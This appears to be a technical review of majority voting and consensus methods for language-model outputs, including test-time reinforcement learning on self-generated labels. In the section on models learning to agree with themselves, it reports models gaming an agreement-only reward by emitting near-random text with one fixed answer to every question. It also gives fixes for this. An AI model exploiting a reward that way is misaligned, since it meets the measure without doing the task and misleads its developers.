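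Prelec and colleagues prove that, with a very large number of ideal voters, the rule always picks the answer that the available evidence best supports. It can still be wrong if that evidence is misleading. Real voters are not ideal, but across 490 two-way decisions in seven studies, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It cut errors by 48% on questions about state capitals and by 14% on a set of trivia questions.

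When art professionals judged whether works of modern art were worth more than $30,000, they knew that most works aren't, and each of them let this count against a high price. Voting therefore counted the same shared knowledge once per person. For a work worth $100,000, a typical professional had a 30% chance of judging it correctly, while the majority was right only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule improved on voting by in effect lowering the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

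The rule depends on an informed minority who know something the others don't and can predict how the others will vote. Samples from one model include no obvious equivalent of this minority. A sample that answers "no" comes from the same model as the samples that answer "yes", and it may have reached its answer through a lucky step in the reasoning. This may partly explain why the rule brought no consistent gain when Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tried it on language models.

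### Giving some voters more weight

Different models do differ in what they know, and a vote can take account of that if it gives better models more weight. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derived the best weights for questions with K options and models that err independently. If a model is right with probability x, its weight should be

w = log[ (K − 1) × x / (1 − x) ]

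With four options, a model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 3.3, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 1.5. The better model therefore outvotes two of the weaker ones but not three. When all the voters are equally accurate, their weights are equal and the rule becomes ordinary majority voting. Accuracy weights therefore don't help with repeated samples from one model, which all have the same accuracy.

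Models' accuracies are usually unknown without an answer key, so Ai and colleagues estimate them from how often each pair of models agrees over many questions. If most models are better than guessing and their errors are unrelated, a model that often agrees with the others is probably accurate. But if two models make the same errors, they will also agree often, and the estimates will be too high for both.

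Agreement data of this kind can also replace the predictions that the surprisingly popular rule needs. Ai and colleagues proved that the rule should then do worse than majority voting on average. In their example, two models are always right and two guess at random on yes-or-no questions. In a quarter of cases, both guessers are wrong and the vote ties 2–2. The two reliable models always agree, so their answers are more predictable. The surprisingly popular rule discounts predictable votes, so it picks the guessers' wrong answer in these ties. It is right 75% of the time, compared with 87.5% for majority voting with random tie-breaks.

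Ai and colleagues therefore reversed the correction so that it rewards predictable votes, and the reversed version gives the right answer every time here. This doesn't refute Prelec and colleagues, because their voters make a new prediction for each question, while averages over many questions can't show that "Philadelphia" is a tempting mistake on this particular question.

In tests with GPT-4o and three smaller models, the estimated weights raised accuracy over majority voting from 72.2% to 73.7% on judging which of two responses is better, and from 89.3% to 90.4% on MMLU. The best single model scored 73.1% and 91.0% on the same tasks. Ai and colleagues don't report how many wrong majority answers the weights corrected or how many correct ones they overturned. They say the weights correctly answered 5.22% of the questions that voting got wrong on the first task, but this figure is the net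 gain divided by voting's error rate. If the weights also overturned some correct answers, they must have corrected more than 5.22% of the wrong ones.

The weights may help mostly by breaking ties. Ai and colleagues repeated the test on MMLU questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option. The correct answer can have at most two votes on these questions, so an unweighted vote can be right only by winning a tie. The unweighted vote was right on 17.2% of the questions and the weighted vote on 24.8%. If the unweighted vote broke ties at random, it won about half of them, so about 34% of the questions were tied. The weighted vote could then have made its whole gain by winning about 72% of those ties.

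### Delegation between samples

When all samples come from one model, the evidence has to come from the samples themselves. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) used two things that a vote discards: how consistent the answers are within small groups of samples, and how similar the written reasoning is between groups. For each of 12,032 multiple-choice questions, they drew 128 samples from Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and divided them into 16 groups of eight.

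Each group starts with one vote for its most common answer. It keeps more of that vote when its eight samples agree more, and passes the rest to groups with similar reasoning. Those groups keep part of what they receive and pass on the rest, until all the weight is assigned to answers.

Ten groups gave the wrong answer to a philosophy question and six gave the correct one. The ten used unrelated arguments, while the six used similar ones. The ten were therefore more similar to the six than to one another, so more than half of the weight they gave away went to the six. The correct answer finished with a total weight of 8.9, against 7.1 for the wrong one.

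Sakai and colleagues worked out when such a reversal happens. If k groups form the majority, m the minority, and n is their total, the minority wins when

n × (r₁λ₁ − r₂λ₂) > k − m

Here r is the weight a side gives away divided by the weight it keeps, λ is the share of the given-away weight that crosses to the other side, and the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the majority and the minority. In the philosophy question this is

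16 × (2.49 × 0.534 − 2.06 × 0.481) ≈ 5.4

which exceeds the lead of four votes. The formula treats all groups on a side as alike, but it still predicted the outcome on 96.5% of the questions where the leading answer had fewer than 12 of the 16 votes and one of the top two answers won.

The inequality does not depend on which side is right. On one engineering question with seven groups on each side, the groups with the wrong answer were more consistent, and delegation chose their answer. The method works on average only because consistent groups are right more often than inconsistent ones.

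Sakai and colleagues report that delegation raised accuracy from 40.7% to 42.2%. On the closer questions, it corrected 366 wrong answers but replaced 185 correct answers with wrong ones, so one in three of the changes that affected accuracy was for the worse. Another version, which weighted each group by how varied its reasoning was, corrected 187 answers and made only 39 wrong, but it raised accuracy less.

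The comparison probably favours delegation, though, because the baseline was a vote among the 16 group winners, with every tie counted as wrong. That vote doesn't account for whether a group split 8–0 or 4–3–1, and delegation restores some of that information. A direct count of all 128 samples would also have used it, and would be a fairer baseline.

### Reading the solutions

A written solution contains more information than its final answer, and another model can read it. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a model to take eight solutions to a mathematics problem, look for mistakes and useful steps, and write its own solution. They started from Qwen3-1.7B and used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when its final answer matched the known one.

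The choice of training problems affected the model's accuracy. If the majority is correct in most of the training examples, the model gets little practice at recovering a correct minority answer. If the majority is wrong in all of them, the model rarely earns a reward. Zhao and colleagues got the best results with up to one correct-majority example for every two wrong-majority examples. On AIME 2025, this mixture led to 50.0% accuracy, compared with 46.1% when every majority was wrong and 46.7% with all the available examples. Without training, the same model scored 44.9%, slightly below the 45.9% for majority voting.

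Across four competitions, the trained model beat voting by 2.8 to 5.4 points. When the solutions came from the larger Qwen3-8B, it beat voting by 0.8 to 8.4 points. Training the original model directly on the same problems improved its accuracy much less, so the gain didn't come only from seeing more mathematics.

Because the model writes a new solution, this method isn't limited by coverage. In one example, none of the eight solutions had the right area for a region in space, but the model combined their methods to find it. The method may therefore help when the correct answer is missing from the samples, as well as when it is outvoted.

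Zhao and colleagues show that their model improved on voting most when the leading answer had few votes, and scored about the same as voting when it had many. They don't report how often the model overturned a correct leading answer, so the similar scores could mean that it left large majorities alone, or that it corrected wrong majorities about as often as it overturned correct ones.

#### Learning from a debate

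In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,754 questions, read one another's reasoning and revised their answers over two rounds. They ended up split two to one on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right on 175 of these, or about a quarter.

He and colleagues trained a small classifier, built from decision trees, to predict when the dissenter is right. It uses 22 features of the debate, such as whether the dissenter held its position throughout, how often each side endorsed the other's arguments, and how GPT-4o rated the reasoning. The classifier made 39 correct changes and 9 wrong ones, which raised accuracy by 1.7 points. When GPT-4o read the same debates and ruled on every split itself, it made 70 correct changes and 94 wrong ones.

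The count of wrong changes may be too high. For a rule that always trusts the dissenter, the count is 511, which covers every split where the dissenter was wrong, including any where the majority was also wrong and the change couldn't lower accuracy. The classifier also had an advantage over the judge. For each benchmark, He and colleagues chose the classifier's confidence threshold for changing an answer using the same predictions on which they reported the results. They acknowledge that some of the gain may come from lucky thresholds. With one threshold for all six benchmarks, the best possible gain was 1.1 points.

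### Disagreement between models as a warning

None of this helps when all the samples give the same wrong answer, since there is no minority to recover. Another model may still disagree, which at least shows that something is wrong. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turned this into a score. They measure how similar a model's samples are to one another and how similar they are to samples from other models, and compute

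uncertainty within the model = 1 − similarity to its own samples

uncertainty between models = similarity to its own samples − similarity to other models' samples

If a model's samples have an average similarity of 0.95 to one another and 0.40 to those of other models, the two scores are 0.05 (1 − 0.95) and 0.55 (0.95 − 0.40). The model's answers are consistent with one another but differ from those of the other models. Adding the scores cancels out the model's similarity to itself and leaves 1 minus its similarity to the other models, or 0.60.

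Hamidieh and colleagues tested this on ten tasks with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different companies. Even on the 5% of questions where a model's own samples agreed most closely, its disagreement with other models was significantly higher when its answer was wrong.

With the same number of samples, the combined score separated right from wrong answers better than the within-model score on every task. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, AUROC rose by 0.15. A program that declined to answer the 20% of those questions with the highest uncertainty was right on 69.2% of the rest, compared with 66.2% when it used agreement within one model. On short factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

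The method relies on models giving similar answers when they are right and different ones when they are wrong. It works less well for summaries, where many different texts are acceptable, and it misses errors that all the models share. There could be many of these, since models from different companies often choose the same wrong option. The warning also doesn't show which model is right. Two models can each give a different wrong answer with high confidence, so a flagged question still has to be checked by a verifier or a person, or left unanswered.

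### What would justify preferring a minority?

To improve accuracy, a method should switch to a minority answer only when that answer is more likely to be right than the majority's. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the minority is right rather than the majority. They equal the usual odds for such a minority, multiplied by how many times more often the evidence appears when the minority is right than when the majority is.

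In the debates, the dissenter was right in 175 splits and wrong in 511. If the majority was right in all 511, siding with a dissenter raises accuracy only when the evidence for doing so is more than 2.9 times as common for correct dissenters as for incorrect ones. GPT-4o backed 40% of the correct dissenters and 18% of the incorrect ones, a ratio of only 2.2, so acting on its judgment lowered accuracy even though that judgment contained some information. The classifier picked out 22% of the correct dissenters and less than 2% of the incorrect ones, a ratio of nearly 13, which is enough to make about four in five of its changes correct.

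Recovering a correct minority answer requires an estimate of how often minorities are right on that kind of question, which takes a sample of questions with known answers. It also requires evidence independent of the vote count, such as a program's output, the voters' past accuracy or a flaw in the majority's reasoning.

The usual odds can vary widely with the type of question. Dissenters were right in 47% of the splits on commonsense questions but in only 14% on questions about what a pronoun refers to. On the same assumption as before, evidence with a ratio of 1.2 would justify a switch on the commonsense questions, but the pronoun questions would need a ratio above 6. A judge with a ratio of 2.2 on both would improve the commonsense answers and make the pronoun answers worse.

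## What happens when a model is trained on its own majority answers?

Majority voting takes many samples for every question. To avoid taking so many, developers can train a model on the winning answers, so that a single sample is more likely to give the answer a vote would have chosen. The method needs no answer key, so it can be used on questions that nobody has solved. But whenever the majority is wrong, the model trains on a wrong answer.

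### The training loop

The training uses reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward responses more likely. In each round, a program draws a group of responses to a question from the model and uses the most frequent answer as the label. Responses with that answer get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then makes responses with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. The updated model generates the responses for the next round's vote.

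Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer to a question 45% of the time and the correct answer 35% of the time, and scatters the other 20%. The wrong answer wins the vote, so the average reward is 0.45. Samples with the wrong answer end up with 1 − 0.45 = +0.55, while correct samples get −0.45, the same as the scattered ones. On a second question, the correct answer has 30% and no wrong answer has more than 10%. If each round multiplies the odds of the leading answer by 1.5, the probabilities change as follows:

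| Round | Question 1: wrong answer | Question 1: correct answer | Question 2: correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 35% | 30% |
| 1 | 55% | 29% | 39% |
| 2 | 65% | 22% | 49% |
| 5 | 86% | 9% | 76% |
| 10 | 98% | 1% | 96% |

The average accuracy of a single sample rises from 32.5% to about 49%, although a vote over many samples would get one of the two questions right both before and after training. The correct answer to the first question almost disappears. Sixteen samples would have included it 99.9% of the time before training, but only 19% after ten rounds. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a proof that this kind of training pushes the probability of a question's leading answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

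In a small vote, the correct answer can also win by chance, even when the model gives the wrong answer more often. A vote of 64 samples on the first question would pick the correct answer about one time in six. One training step on that result would raise the correct answer to 45% and lower the wrong one to 38%, putting the correct answer ahead. Real training steps are usually smaller, so one lucky vote would rarely be enough to do this.

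### Large gains without an answer key

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, applied this loop to the test questions themselves, without showing the model their answers, and called it test-time reinforcement learning. For each question, 64 samples voted on the label and 32 of them went into the training. The table shows the accuracy of a single sample, in percent, before and after training on each benchmark (AMC, like AIME, is a mathematics competition):

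| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

The larger Qwen model did almost as well on MATH-500 when Zuo and colleagues trained it on its own majority answers as when they trained it on the test's true answers.

Some of these gains may have little to do with mathematical ability. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 32.5% of the second-hardest group, which suggests that something other than difficulty held it back. After training, it solved 71.2% and 58.7%, and its average response to the easiest problems shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so many of the original ones probably rambled without reaching a clear final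 answer.

On AIME 2024, the majority answer used as the label was correct for only 37% of the questions at the start, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to "lucky hits". Suppose ten samples include one correct answer, two copies of the same wrong answer and seven other wrong answers, all different. The label is wrong, but those seven samples still correctly get a reward of zero. However, when the label is wrong, every positive reward goes to a wrong answer, so high reward accuracy doesn't explain how the model could improve on those questions.

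### Has the model learned anything new?

On AMC, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's single-sample accuracy after training was more than 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy of a majority vote over 16 samples before training. Training therefore did more than strengthen the leading answer to each question, since that alone could not make a single sample more accurate than the original vote.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, attribute this to the model using the same parameters for every question. Each update combines the rewards from a batch of questions, and they found that a question's own rewards accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In the first batch of 256 problems for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong for 76. They estimated that the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of these.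 Presumably, what the model learns from correctly labelled problems carries over to the mislabelled ones.

Training a model on its own majority answers works only if the wrong labels don't all push the model in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues tested this by comparing updates from altered rewards with the update from true labels, using a measure that is 1 when two updates point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Flipping about 20% of the rewards at random left the value at 1. Flipping the same share by a rule, which marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right, lowered it to 0.29. Errors from majority voting behaved like the random flips on these mathematics problems. Wilson and colleagues expect worse results where one misconception affects many questions, or where training repeats the same questions, as test-time training does.

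To separate learning from mere concentration, one can compare single samples with large votes on questions outside the training set. Wilson and colleagues did this on MATH-500 after 20 training steps with either majority labels or true ones. These are the gains in percentage points:

| Training labels | Single sample | Vote of 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answers | +23.7 | +2.6 |
| True answers | +26.2 | +9.9 |

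Training on majority labels produced about nine tenths of the gain in single-sample accuracy that training on true labels did, but only about a quarter of the gain in majority-vote accuracy. Most of the improvement therefore came from making the most common answers even more likely. But training also changed some majority answers. Of the 134 hardest problems, 66 had a wrong majority before training, and 13 of these had a correct one afterwards, about three times as many as resampling the untrained model would produce by chance. Only 4.4% of the problems with a correct majority lost it.

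*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a small Qwen model trained on AMC problems. Most of the problems the model solved after training were ones it had already got right by majority vote before training, though it occasionally solved new ones.

When majority-vote accuracy improves, the model's most common answers have changed, but it may already have been giving the correct answers less often. Coverage with many samples is a better test of whether the model can reach answers it couldn't before. Ten steps into training, coverage with 64 samples on the hardest problems was about the same with majority labels (86.2%) as with true labels (85.5%). By then, true labels didn't seem to have brought more answers within reach than majority labels had.

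### When the model learns to agree with itself

The reward depends only on agreement, so a model can earn the maximum by giving the same answer to every question. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) saw this happen with Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. They trained it on its majority answers to one of three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on other competitions. At its best, it was about twice as accurate as before training, and with two of the three training sets it was roughly as accurate as a model trained with true answers.

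On DAPO, the largest and hardest set, with 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The reward jumped at the same time because the samples agreed almost perfectly. The model was writing a string of near-random tokens followed by the same final answer, whatever the question. Training with true answers on the same problems kept improving the model.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes two science questions that Qwen2.5-3B answered after 846 steps of training on majority rewards. The model calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the correct formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. All the samples agreed, so both responses earned full reward. In the first question in the table, training strengthened a mistake that the model already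 tended to make, but here it replaced answers that the model could still work out.

Test-time training on the 30 questions of AIME 2024 didn't cause a collapse. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that with so few questions, the model's sampled answers to each one soon agree. Every reward then equals the group average, and the model has nothing left to learn from. With a large set, the model keeps seeing new questions, so training rewards a habit that produces agreement on all of them.

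Size can't be the whole explanation, though. Wang and colleagues applied Zuo and colleagues' method to five small models on six benchmarks and scored the final version of each model instead of the best one reached during training. Accuracy rose in 23 of the 30 combinations, fell in four and collapsed in three. Two of the collapses were on AIME 2025, which also has only 30 questions, and involved models that had been right less than 1% of the time before training. Of the four that fell, the largest drop was on a set of 1,351 mathematics questions, where Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct went from 39.5% to 10.9%.

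Wilson and colleagues found that errors cancelled each other, but this doesn't rule out a collapse later in training. Their run covered about 5,100 problems, while the decline on DAPO began after roughly 6,400 to 9,600. They also found that errors from successive steps shared a slight common direction, so small errors could build up over a longer run.

### Preventing a collapse

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid or delay the collapse:

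- Stop training when accuracy peaks on a small set with known answers. Holding back 1% of DAPO was enough.
- Take all the labels from the original model, so that the model in training can't earn more by changing them.
- Train only on the easiest third of the problems, which one can pick without an answer key by choosing those with the highest agreement rate.

Labels from the original model gave about the same accuracy as updated ones and made training more stable. But Wilson and colleagues found that, as training went on, the original model's labels were nearly as accurate as new ones but provided much less of the update that true labels would have given.

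Wang and colleagues instead make smaller updates on questions where the vote is close. Their method matched or beat the best of three existing ones in 24 of 30 combinations. It reduces the damage from close votes but, as they point out, can't detect a wrong answer that wins by a wide margin. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes accepting a majority answer as correct only when agreement is strong. This has the same limit, because a model's answers can agree strongly on a wrong answer, as gpt-4.1's often did on GPQA.

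Correcting wrong majority labels requires evidence from outside the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes checking answers with external tools before they become labels, so that a popular wrong answer doesn't gain votes with each round of training. Ma and Zhang's executed programs similarly provided outside evidence, which more votes from the same model would not have done.

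### Training on consensus texts

For translations and summaries, training can use similarity instead of a vote. *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2026) rewards each sample with its average BLEURT similarity to the group, which is the same score that MBR selection uses. GRPO then makes texts with above-average scores more likely. With 32 samples, MBR selection makes 1,024 comparisons for each text it returns. The trained model generates only one text, so it needs no comparisons.

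They trained a Llama and a Mistral model to translate from English into three languages. COMET, which played no part in the training, gave these average scores against human reference translations:

| Method | COMET |
|---|---|
| Original model, one sample | 0.616 |
| Training with random rewards | 0.638 |
| MBR selection from the original model | 0.711 |
| Training on consensus | 0.719 |
| Training on consensus, without scaling rewards by their spread | 0.748 |

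The standard version beat MBR selection in only three of the six combinations of model and language, so its small average lead is weak evidence that it is better. The version without scaling did better overall. Training can beat selection because MBR selection can only choose among texts the original model writes, while training changes what the model writes. The random rewards serve as a control, showing how much of the gain has nothing to do with consensus.

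*Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns 64 responses into embeddings, keeps the largest cluster, and trains the model to prefer that cluster's most central response to its least central one. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the BLEU score for German-to-English translation from 16.4 to 20.2. When the researchers reversed the pairs, so that the model learned to prefer the least central response, it nearly always scored worse than before training. This shows that the gains depended on which response the model learned to prefer, not on extra training alone.

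Jiang and colleagues also measured diversity. In the trained Qwen2.5-7B, the spread of the responses' embeddings was 13% to 21% smaller for translations and 11% to 16% smaller for summaries, which means the responses had become more alike in meaning. Their vocabulary barely changed, with the proportion of distinct words falling by at most 1.5 percentage points. Part of the increased similarity could be an improvement, since a model that makes fewer translation errors will also produce more similar translations. Jiang and colleagues suggest raising the temperature to get more variety.

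Ichihara and colleagues tracked how much quality scores varied between samples for the same source text, and found that this variation shrank during training, more for translations than for summaries. They didn't measure diversity directly, and very different translations can be equally good, so the smaller variation in quality doesn't prove that the texts had become alike.

Neither study measured specificity, for instance by checking whether summaries kept the names and figures from the original article. Their quality scores therefore don't show whether training on consensus makes a model's writing more generic.

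## How do differently worded correct answers split the vote?

A correct answer can lose a majority vote even when most of the samples give it. Suppose someone asks a model ten times when a certain bridge opened:

| Answer | Samples | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March 1932 | 4 | No |
| 12 May 1932 | 3 | Yes |
| May 12, 1932 | 2 | Yes |
| the twelfth of May 1932 | 1 | Yes |

Six samples give the date as 12 May, but no single wording of it has more than three votes, so a program that counts identical strings returns 12 March, which has four. This is called vote splitting.

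More samples don't help if these proportions reflect the model's probabilities, because the March date is then its most common string.

Similar candidates in an election can divide their supporters in the same way. In 1987 the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed a test for voting rules called independence of clones, where clones are candidates whom every voter ranks with nobody else in between. A rule passes if adding or removing a clone never changes whether the winner comes from that group, or which candidate outside it wins. A rule that counts only first choices fails. Voters' rankings show which candidates are clones, but samples from a model include no rankings, so a program has to judge which answers mean the same thing, and it can get this wrong.

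Grouping answers by meaning doesn't always help, even when the grouping is perfect. If the wrong date had been worded three ways and the correct date only one way, exact matching would have returned the correct date and grouping would have returned the wrong one. Grouping raises accuracy only if the model's most common meaning is correct more often than its most common wording.

### Standard forms and entailment

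The simplest remedy is to normalise the answers, or rewrite them in a standard form, before counting. A program could turn all three versions of 12 May into 1932-05-12 and then count six votes against four. For mathematics it could strip units and convert fractions to decimals, or use algebra software to check whether two formulas are equal. The rules have to suit the type of answer, though. Deleting punctuation is harmless for names, but it turns 1.5 into 15 and −5 into 5. Answers written as sentences usually have no standard form.

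Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced a more general approach in 2023 as part of semantic entropy, a method for measuring uncertainty. It uses an entailment model, which judges whether one statement follows from another. The program takes each answer in turn, together with the question, and compares it with one member of each existing group. If the two answers follow from each other, the new answer joins that group, and if it fits no group, it starts a new one.

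Two answers are grouped together only if each follows from the other. "It opened in 1932" follows from "It opened on 12 May 1932", but the reverse doesn't hold, so they are counted separately. This prevents a vague answer from linking two precise answers that contradict each other. But a sample that gives only "May 1932" adds nothing to the vote for 12 May, although it supports May over March.

Semantic entropy measures how widely the samples spread over these groups, and a program can also use the groups for voting. In the bridge example, grouping raises the agreement rate from 40% to 60% and changes the winning answer. Comparing answers by their exact wording can therefore make a model look less certain than it is.

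### Grouping answers by distance

Entailment models compare answers in pairs, which becomes slow with many long responses. A faster option is to convert each response into an embedding and treat responses with nearby embeddings as similar in meaning. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

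Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026), in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, start with each response in its own group and repeatedly merge the closest groups. They choose the number of groups using a score that is high when responses lie close to their own group and far from the nearest other group. Their method then returns the response closest to the largest group's average. The score isn't defined for a single group, so without a special rule the method would divide the responses even if they all said the same thing, which can happen with open-ended prompts.

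With Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, this beat picking a response at random by up to 17 percentage points on MATH-500 and up to 4 points on programming tasks. On news summaries, the gain was only about one point of ROUGE-1, which measures shared words. Ontalvilla and colleagues suggest that the summaries were already similar, and that ROUGE-1 may score good paraphrases too low.

*GCoT-Decoding* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) groups answers in a single pass. Each answer joins the first group whose original member has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to it, or starts a new group if there is none. The method weights each answer by the model's confidence in it and picks the group with the highest total. On reading questions from the SQuAD benchmark, 54.6% of the answers chosen this way from Gemma-7B's responses contained the reference answer, compared with 41.9% when choosing the single most confident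 response.

After finding the winning group, a program still has to choose which member to return. Luo and colleagues got nearly identical results from four ways of forming groups (54.4% to 54.7%). But returning the member nearest the group's centre, instead of the original member, lowered the result from 54.6% to 47.8%. Part of this drop may be specific to their set-up, which starts each response from a different first token, beginning with the more probable ones, instead of drawing responses at random. A group's original member therefore tends to come from a more probable start.

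### Asking the model to find the consensus

In 2023, Xinyun Chen and colleagues proposed Universal Self-Consistency, which leaves the grouping to the language model. A program puts all the sampled responses into one prompt, asks the model which is most consistent with the others, and returns that response. The method needs no extraction rules or similarity threshold, and it works for any kind of text that fits in the prompt.

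However, the model is not very good at picking a response with the most common answer. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, gave Llama-3.1-8B ten of its own responses to each problem in a mathematics set. The response it picked had the most common answer 72.2% of the time, compared with 64.2% for a random pick. For a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 91.1% and 83.7%.

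Missing the majority isn't always a mistake, because the model may have recognised that another response was better. In that case it is acting as a judge instead of counting votes. On average, though, the choices were less accurate than a plain vote. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over six short-answer benchmarks:

| Model | One sample | Majority vote | Universal Self-Consistency | Oh and Lee's method |
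|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.3 | 72.2 | 67.7 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0 | 77.1 | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.4 | 82.7 | 82.5 | 82.6 |

Oh and Lee's own method adds six special tokens to the end of each response and uses the model's internal representation of them as an embedding. They trained these tokens to place responses with the same final answer close together and those with different answers far apart. With Llama-3.1-8B, the method picked a response with the most common answer on 94.3% of the mathematics problems. A general-purpose embedding isn't trained this way, and it may place two solutions to the same problem close together even if they end in different numbers.

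Adding more responses can make Universal Self-Consistency worse. Ontalvilla and colleagues found that it lost about two points on programming tasks with Llama-3.1-8B as the number of responses grew, and long responses eventually exceeded the model's maximum prompt length. Oh and Lee found that with ten responses, it took 7% to 18% longer than generating the responses alone.

### The Radial Consensus Score

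Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score*, skip the grouping step. Their program extracts the final answer from each sample, turns it into an embedding uᵢ and scales it to length 1. It then computes a weighted average of the embeddings,

c = Σᵢ pᵢuᵢ

and returns the answer with the smallest distance to c. In the basic version every sample has the same weight, 1/N.

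Suppose an ideal embedding places every wording of 12 May at (1, 0) and every wording of 12 March at (0, 1). With six samples for May and four for March, the average is (0.6, 0.4). The May answers are about 0.57 from the average and the March answers about 0.85, so the program returns a May answer. It doesn't need to group matching answers, and it compares each answer with one point instead of with every other answer.

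When embeddings have length 1, the answer nearest the average embedding also has the highest average cosine similarity to all the samples. The basic version is therefore MBR selection applied to final answers, with cosine similarity as the utility function. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the selection rule is not new. The rule shares a weakness with other forms of MBR selection in that it can pick an answer that lies between two groups.

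#### Where the gains appear

Nguyen and colleagues compared their method with exact-match voting on five small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters. On GPQA and SciQ, another set of science questions, the models had to answer in their own words. These are the accuracies in percent for voting and for the basic version of the score, averaged over the five models:

| Benchmark | Answer format | 10 samples | 40 samples |
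|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | free text | 19.5 → 25.6 | 21.5 → 28.9 |
| SciQ | free text | 66.9 → 67.5 | 67.9 → 68.2 |
| Arithmetic | number | 85.2 → 89.4 | 97.2 → 98.3 |
| GSM8K | number | 64.4 → 70.9 | 92.1 → 91.7 |
| Formal logic | multiple choice | 37.7 → 41.3 | 51.0 → 50.5 |

With 40 samples, GPQA accounts for nearly all of the average improvement. Llama-3.2-3B gained the most on GPQA, rising from 17.6% to 29.4%. Where answers had a fixed format, the difference was about one point or less in either direction, as expected if the method mainly corrects vote splitting. SciQ answers are also free text, but many are only a word or two long, so they can be worded in fewer ways.

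The larger gains on numerical questions with ten samples are suspect and may have little to do with wording. On GSM8K, voting had an average accuracy of 77.6% with five samples, 64.4% with ten and 90.9% with 20, and accuracy dipped at ten samples for all five models. Nguyen and colleagues drew a separate set of samples for each size and kept empty or broken responses, so the ten-sample sets may have contained more of these.

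Poor cleanup of the answers before voting may also explain part of the improvement on GPQA. In one example, Gemma-2-9B answered a physics question ten times. Six answers were correct, but all ten strings differed, so the vote was a ten-way tie. The correct ones included "gamma*B", "γB" and "gamma*B. Wait, let me double-check...". A rule that cut off the trailing text and standardised the Greek letter would have given the correct answer six votes without any embeddings.

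The scoring was also lenient. A free-text answer counted as correct if its ROUGE-L score, which measures how many words it shares with the reference answer in the same order, was above 0.3. "The reaction is not exothermic" scores 0.89 against "the reaction is exothermic". Nguyen and colleagues tried cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.5 and their method stayed ahead, but none of those cut-offs would reject the negated sentence.

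#### Other weights

Nguyen and colleagues also tested versions that give some samples more weight, including one that weights each sample by the number of samples with exactly the same string. This partly restores vote splitting, because a string that appears four times has four samples with a weight of four each. In the bridge example, March gets 4 × 4 = 16 and May gets 3 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 14, so March wins again. This version averaged 26.9% on GPQA with 40 samples, compared with 28.9% for equal weights.

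Another version gives more weight to samples that resemble the others. It did well on GPQA but averaged 79.9% on GSM8K with 40 samples, 12 points below plain voting. Nguyen and colleagues warn that these weights favour the group of samples most similar to each other, whether or not it is correct. Weighting by the model's own probability could in principle let a correct minority answer win, but only if the model gives correct answers higher probabilities. With 40 samples on GPQA, this method did slightly worse than equal weighting.

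Small differences in accuracy between versions deserve little weight. According to the paper's formulas, choosing the medoid by squared distance should always give the same answer as the basic version, but the reported accuracies of the two differ by up to four points. The program may have computed one of them differently from its formula.

#### What the proof guarantees

Nguyen and colleagues prove a guarantee for the case where the samples fall into two groups, k correct ones and N − k wrong ones. With equal weights,

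P(correct group wins) ≥ 1 − exp(−NΔ²/2), where Δ = ρ × sin(θ/2) × (2k − N)/N

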